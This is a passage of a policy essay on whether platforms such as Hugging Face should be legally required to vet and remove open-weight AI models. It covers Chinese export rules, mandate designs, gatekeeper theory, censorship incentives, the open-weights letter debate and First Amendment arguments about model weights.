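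If Alibaba published a new Qwen model on Hugging Face, it would be handing the weights to a foreign company, which looks much more like an export than running a chatbot from China does. If the model used a listed technology, Alibaba would probably need permission first, though the draft promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Technology that is already public is exempt, so the older Qwen models and their derivatives could stay where they are. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

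The duty would fall on the Chinese developer, and Hugging Face would not have to check for a licence. But Hugging Face could lose the best new Chinese models because of a decision by the Chinese government, even if the US government never acts.

| Proposal | What it would require of a host | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House draft order, 2025 | Guarantee the security of Chinese models and accept liability | Shelved |
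| Entity List designations over distillation | Nothing directly | Threatened in July 2026; none by mid-October |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | Nothing; companies that use the models would disclose it | Under discussion in November 2026 |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Nothing; it would bar federal agencies from using the models | Introduced in the House on 1 October 2026 |
| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | Nothing; it would bar the Defense Department from using the models and their derivatives | Not law as of mid-October 2026 |
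| House chairmen's report | Nothing in its main recommendations | Advice to Congress and the administration |
| China's export controls | Nothing; developers would need the licence | Draft of 16 October 2026 |

### Five designs for a mandate

Any mandate has to specify who decides that a model is too dangerous, what evidence they need, and how an uploader can object. The main options differ widely on these points.

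| Design | Who decides | On what evidence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new duty | The platform, under its own terms | Whatever it chooses to consider | To the platform; in the EU, also to an outside body |
| Safe harbour that depends on a removal process | The platform, after a notice | The notice, ideally with test results | Counter-notice, then a court |
| Duty of care | The platform for each model; a regulator judges its system as a whole | The platform's own risk assessment | Uploader to the platform; platform to a court if fined |
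| Licensing of the most capable weights | A public agency | Tests before release | Developer to a court |
| Duty of neutral service | Lawmakers and courts | A law that forbids the model | Uploader to a regulator or court |

**Imposing no new duty** would let Hugging Face keep removing models for its own reasons and keep deciding inconsistently, as it did with one uploader's hacking models in October.

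**A conditional safe harbour** would protect a host from lawsuits only if it ran a proper process for complaints. In the United States, Congress would first have to narrow Section 230, which already protects hosts without that condition. The law would also have to define a valid complaint. If an unsupported letter were enough, a company could get a competitor's model taken down for weeks. Congress could prevent this by requiring complaints to come from approved testing organisations and include the test results.

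**A duty of care** would require the host to take reasonable measures against serious harm. Australia's 2024 standard partly works this way, and the bill before its parliament would create a broader duty. The regulator can expect more of Hugging Face than of a university with a few hundred models, but neither can know in advance which decisions the regulator will call unreasonable.

**Licensing** would have an agency, rather than the platform, decide which of the most capable models can be hosted. The agency would test these models and keep a register of those it had approved, and hosts would refuse any other model above a set threshold. A threshold that a host can check is a crude measure of danger, because a host can count a model's parameters automatically from the header of a safetensors file, but nothing in the file shows how much computation went into training or how well the model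 writes malware.

Derivatives are a harder problem, because a compressed copy has a different content hash and wouldn't match the register. Testing thousands of copies separately is impractical, so approval of the original would have to extend to them. The agency would then have to test the original after making the changes an attacker would make. If removing the refusals costs $4,400, testing the model with them in place reveals very little about the risk of releasing the weights.

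**A duty of neutral service** would forbid a host from rejecting lawful models or treating competitors' models worse. Nvidia has promised something similar for Hugging Face, but the promise has no means of enforcement. On its own, this duty would be a bad rule for image adapters, because Hugging Face would have to carry tools for making fake nudes of strangers wherever no law bans them. It makes more sense when applied to ranking and access, or when combined with licensing, so that a platform couldn't quietly drop a model that the agency had approved.

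### The host as the cheapest gatekeeper

Supporters of a mandate can draw on a theory of when the law should make one party police another. In a 1986 article on gatekeepers, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman argued that this makes sense under four conditions: ordinary penalties don't deter the wrongdoers, the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to stop them, wrongdoers can't easily bypass it, and it can detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost. Laws that require banks to report suspicious transfers are a familiar example.

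Penalties do little against an uploader who is anonymous or in a country that won't cooperate. They work much better against an established American developer, which has assets and a reputation to protect. Such a developer also knows its own model far better than Hugging Face does, so a duty on the developer would be simpler than one on the platform.

Hugging Face has some reasons of its own to remove harmful models, such as avoiding bad publicity and keeping its corporate customers. But it benefits from having every model in one place, and US law seldom makes it pay for harm its users cause. Its record on adapters that imitate real people suggests that its incentives to remove harmful models are too weak.

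The theory applies less well to avoidance, because an American host doesn't control ModelScope or BitTorrent and removing weights mainly deters casual users. It applies least well to detection, which would require expert reviewers and produce mostly false alarms.

The platforms would have much less work to do if somebody else detected the dangerous models. A government institute or an accredited laboratory could identify a dangerous model and send the platforms its hash. The platforms could then block exact copies and trace the derivatives with little effort. The gatekeeper argument therefore strongly supports requiring platforms to act on a public body's finding, but only weakly supports requiring them to search 3 million models for danger.

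### Private censorship

Civil liberties groups have long worried about laws that make private companies judge what other people may publish. They argue that a company will remove any file it has doubts about, because it faces a penalty for leaving an unlawful file online, usually faces none for removing a lawful one, and earns very little from any single file. They add that the uploader can't then complain that the government has violated their rights, because a private company made the decision.

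Some rough arithmetic shows how strong the incentive could be. Hugging Face earns on average about $50 a year per model:

$150 million ÷ 3 million models = $50

Under California's AB 853, the labelling law that will cover model hosts from January 2027, the penalty is $5,000 a day for each violation. A 1 per cent chance of one day's penalty would cost as much as the average model brings in:

1% × $5,000 = $50

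The average is misleading for famous models, which attract customers, but most uploads earn the company nothing at all.

The Build, a software developer's blog, predicts that hosts will respond to this law with filters, blocks on Californian users or forms that every uploader must sign, instead of judging each model. GitHub's removal of the Tornado Cash code in 2022 is evidence that hosts do overreact, since the Treasury later confirmed that people could publish it. The California law covers only systems with more than a million monthly users, but in August 2026 the state's legislature was considering a bill, SB 1000, that would remove this limit. The law could then cover a hobbyist's image model too, though the word "knowingly" would still protect a host that did not know a model broke the rules.

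Supporters of a mandate usually argue that platforms already remove whatever they like. Hugging Face's own policy, for example, sets no deadline for answering a complaint. A mandate could therefore leave uploaders better off, but only if it required platforms to give reasons and offer a real appeal. European experience suggests that appeals help, since platforms there have reversed 30 per cent of the decisions that users appealed. The 2025 draft order apparently offered uploaders no such protections.

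Informal pressure is worse than either, because if Hugging Face dropped a model after a phone call from an official, the uploader would have no government decision to appeal. Axios quotes a source who expects procurement rules, threats and public campaigns to push Chinese models out without a ban. Just Security lists warning letters from intelligence agencies and appearances before hostile committees among the ideas officials have floated.

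### The open-weights letter and its critics

The technology industry made its case against restrictions on 24 July in NVIDIA's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Hugging Face and Microsoft were among the first 25 signatories. GitHub, OpenAI and Google joined within days, and a later copy on Microsoft's website also lists Amazon. The signatories ask Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They accept that unlawful copying of closed models is a problem, and want targeted laws and contracts to deal with it.

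Its argument about competition starts from the fact that a company with its own copy of a model doesn't depend on one supplier and can change providers, alter the model and keep its data in-house. Two days earlier, nearly 200 start-ups had written to President Trump that a ban on Chinese models would raise their costs and entrench a few dominant American providers.

DoorDash told the House committees in their investigation that replacing a Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. A start-up whose only product is a fine-tuned Qwen model would have a harder time than a large company like DoorDash. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favours a tough line on China, draws the opposite lesson from the low prices. He told Smalley that companies will ignore security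 to save money up front, and that China knows it.

The letter also argues that open models help defenders, who can inspect them and use the same class of tools as attackers. People have often cited Hugging Face's use of a Chinese model after the July break-in as an example. The argument also assumes that attackers would have similar tools even if hosts removed the model, and that defenders can respond about as fast as attackers can strike. Both assumptions are plausible for software, where a company can often fix a flaw within days.

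Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disputes the second premise as it applies to biology. In a reply Anthropic published on 27 July, he worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders, and wants tests to settle the question.

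Amodei denies some critics' accusation that Anthropic wants to ban its competitors, and he calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing to prevent misuse, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He supports tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

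Amodei's objection to a ban on business use is good, but it doesn't apply to a duty on hosts, because Hugging Face serves both attackers and businesses. He doesn't discuss hosts. If the tests he wants showed that an open model was too dangerous, somebody would have to stop its release. An American developer could obey, but if a foreign developer refused, the platforms would be the obvious place to enforce the result.

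Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, takes the other side. His company signed the letter at the outset, and he has since promised that the site will stay open and neutral under Nvidia. His position allows Hugging Face to remove some models, as it already does, but leaves that choice to the company.

Both sides have money at stake. ComplexDiscovery notes that Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and that several other signatories publish such models or invest in start-ups that use them. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's position defensible in principle but notes that it also suits a well-funded developer. OpenAI signed the letter even though Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, had called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in better ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026)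 disputes his view and argues that the US government's complaints against Moonshot really concern fraudulent accounts and smuggled chips.

### Would a mandate entrench the largest companies?

David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, wrote in July that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". He is concerned about regulatory capture, in which an industry's biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. If testing costs several million dollars, a large laboratory can easily afford it, but a small one may give up. Amodei would avoid this by exempting less capable models. He also told Fortune (2026) that open models only partly solve the concentration of power, because training and running them still takes a great deal of computing.

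A duty to review models would impose fixed costs on hosts, such as lawyers, testers and staff for appeals. Microsoft could easily pay these, and so could Hugging Face under Nvidia. A university that keeps a mirror of a few hundred models probably couldn't, and might close it. A rule meant to control a powerful platform could therefore leave that platform with fewer rivals.

AB 853 is flawed because its definition of a hosting platform has no minimum size, so it covers even the smallest hosts. Lawmakers could exempt small hosts, as the EU's Digital Services Act does for some duties. But uploaders would have a good reason to move dangerous models to those hosts, where even a few thousand downloads might be too many. It would be better to vary the duties by size than to exempt small hosts entirely. Every host could be required to remove models that a public body had identified, which takes little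 work, while only the largest would have to trace derivatives or report on their work.

### American control over other countries' access

Both platforms are American, so a US mandate would determine what researchers in Kenya or Brazil can easily download. Those researchers can't vote in American elections and might have no right to appeal. US sanctions law already restricts users abroad, and GitHub restricted the accounts of developers in Iran under it in 2019. But sanctions apply to particular countries and people, while removing a model from Hugging Face would affect users everywhere.

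Blocking a model only in the United States would respect other countries' choices, and would be appropriate for a model that breaks only an American law. It would do little against cyberattacks or biological weapons, since an attacker who downloads the model abroad can still harm people in the United States. The American government therefore has a legitimate interest in whether the site distributes models that pose these dangers anywhere in the world.

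A broad mandate could also defeat its own purpose. If American officials removed models for commercial or political reasons, foreign users would have good reason to move to ModelScope, and China would control more of the world's access to models. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, calls a categorical ban on Chinese open models "imprudent and short-sighted". An agreement between several governments on a few extreme dangers would be easier to defend. Amodei thinks China might cooperate on tests for biological weapons because it has as much to fear from those weapons as anyone else.

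### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment limits any US mandate. If publishing weights counts as speech, a law that requires permission beforehand is a prior restraint, which courts treat with great suspicion. A court might apply strict scrutiny, under which a law must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. If the law affects speech only incidentally, the court would apply intermediate scrutiny, an easier test under which the law must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restrict no more speech than necessary.

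People who argue that model weights are speech usually start with the case of Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s. The State Department refused to let him publish it without a licence. A federal appeals court ruled in his favour, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other much as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled before the court could rule again. Other appeals courts have since agreed that source code can be speech, but in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) one of them upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs.

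Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that these cases don't extend to weights. A programmer can read source code and learn how it works, but even an expert learns almost nothing from reading the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. He argues that people use weights mainly to make a computer do something. He also borrows an objection from another law professor, Orin Kerr, that a padlock isn't speech, even though handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works.

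In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) takes the opposite view of language models. He says the program that runs a model is a set of instructions, while the weights are data that represent the text the model learned from. Developers choose that text with care, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. He argues that courts protect this kind of choice when editors make it. People can't read the weights, but he points out that they can't read the grooves of a compact disc either, and the music on it has full protection.

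Paradis is right that a file doesn't lose protection just because people can't read it. But a compact disc plays back what its makers recorded, while a language model produces new text that nobody chose and that its developer might reject. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, by Rozenshtein and two co-authors, had already made this point about models' outputs, and Paradis was answering that article. The comparison with an editor also gets weaker as the model's abilities become more practical. A point of view is much easier to see in a model's account of an election than in its skill at finding flaws in a browser. Paradis limits his argument to language models and assumes that a model of protein folding has only the protection of scientific data, so even on his view a specialised biological model would be easier to regulate.

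The rights of users could matter more than those of developers. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, including from an AI model. This matters for Chinese models because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A Chinese developer such as Moonshot might therefore be unable to object to a ban, but its American users could. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) the Court struck down a law that held back communist propaganda sent from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. Rozenshtein accepts that users may have a right to run models, but replies that most users run them on a company's servers and don't need the weights.

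A restriction's chance of surviving in court would therefore depend heavily on the reason for it. The House chairmen worry partly about the "priorities, assumptions, and choices" of developers who answer to Beijing. A ban on that ground would come close to a ban on ideas. A rule that applied to every model able to carry out certain cyberattacks, whoever made it, would have a much better chance.

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a social media company's choices about what to display deserve the same First Amendment protection as an editor's. Hugging Face could cite that case against a duty of neutral service. The argument would be weaker if, as Rozenshtein holds, weights are not speech, because choosing among them would be more like a shop choosing its stock. His position would therefore make it easier for a government both to ban a model and to force a platform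 to carry one.

### What a licensing system would need

No court has yet decided whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, concludes that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. Mark and Scher (2025), who want to constrain dangerous AI, think in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they still classify limits on open release as a prior restraint.

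The Supreme Court set out the basic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The Court held that such a board must decide within a short, fixed time. To stop a film, the board must go to court itself and prove its case, and the court must rule promptly. These rules keep officials from suppressing a film by doing nothing.

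For model weights, the law would also have to define danger by measurable abilities, such as success at specified hacking tasks. A vague standard like "harmful to national security" would let officials reject models for political reasons. The developer would need to see the evidence, but the tests under the June 2026 executive order are classified, so a lawyer with a security clearance could examine the results on the developer's behalf. People who had published derivatives should also be able to object, since they could lose their work because of somebody else's model.

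A ban should expire unless the agency renews it. According to the House chairmen, open weights matched the abilities of a restricted model within five months, and keeping one model off Hugging Face achieves little once people can freely download several others like it.

The hardest part is deciding what should happen if the agency misses its deadline. Under the film rules, the cinema could show the film, and a court could still stop it later. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, so one late decision could make the review pointless. But if a missed deadline counts as a refusal, officials can suppress a model by never reviewing it. A reasonable compromise would let the developer publish when the time runs out unless a judge, after seeing the test results, grants a single short extension.
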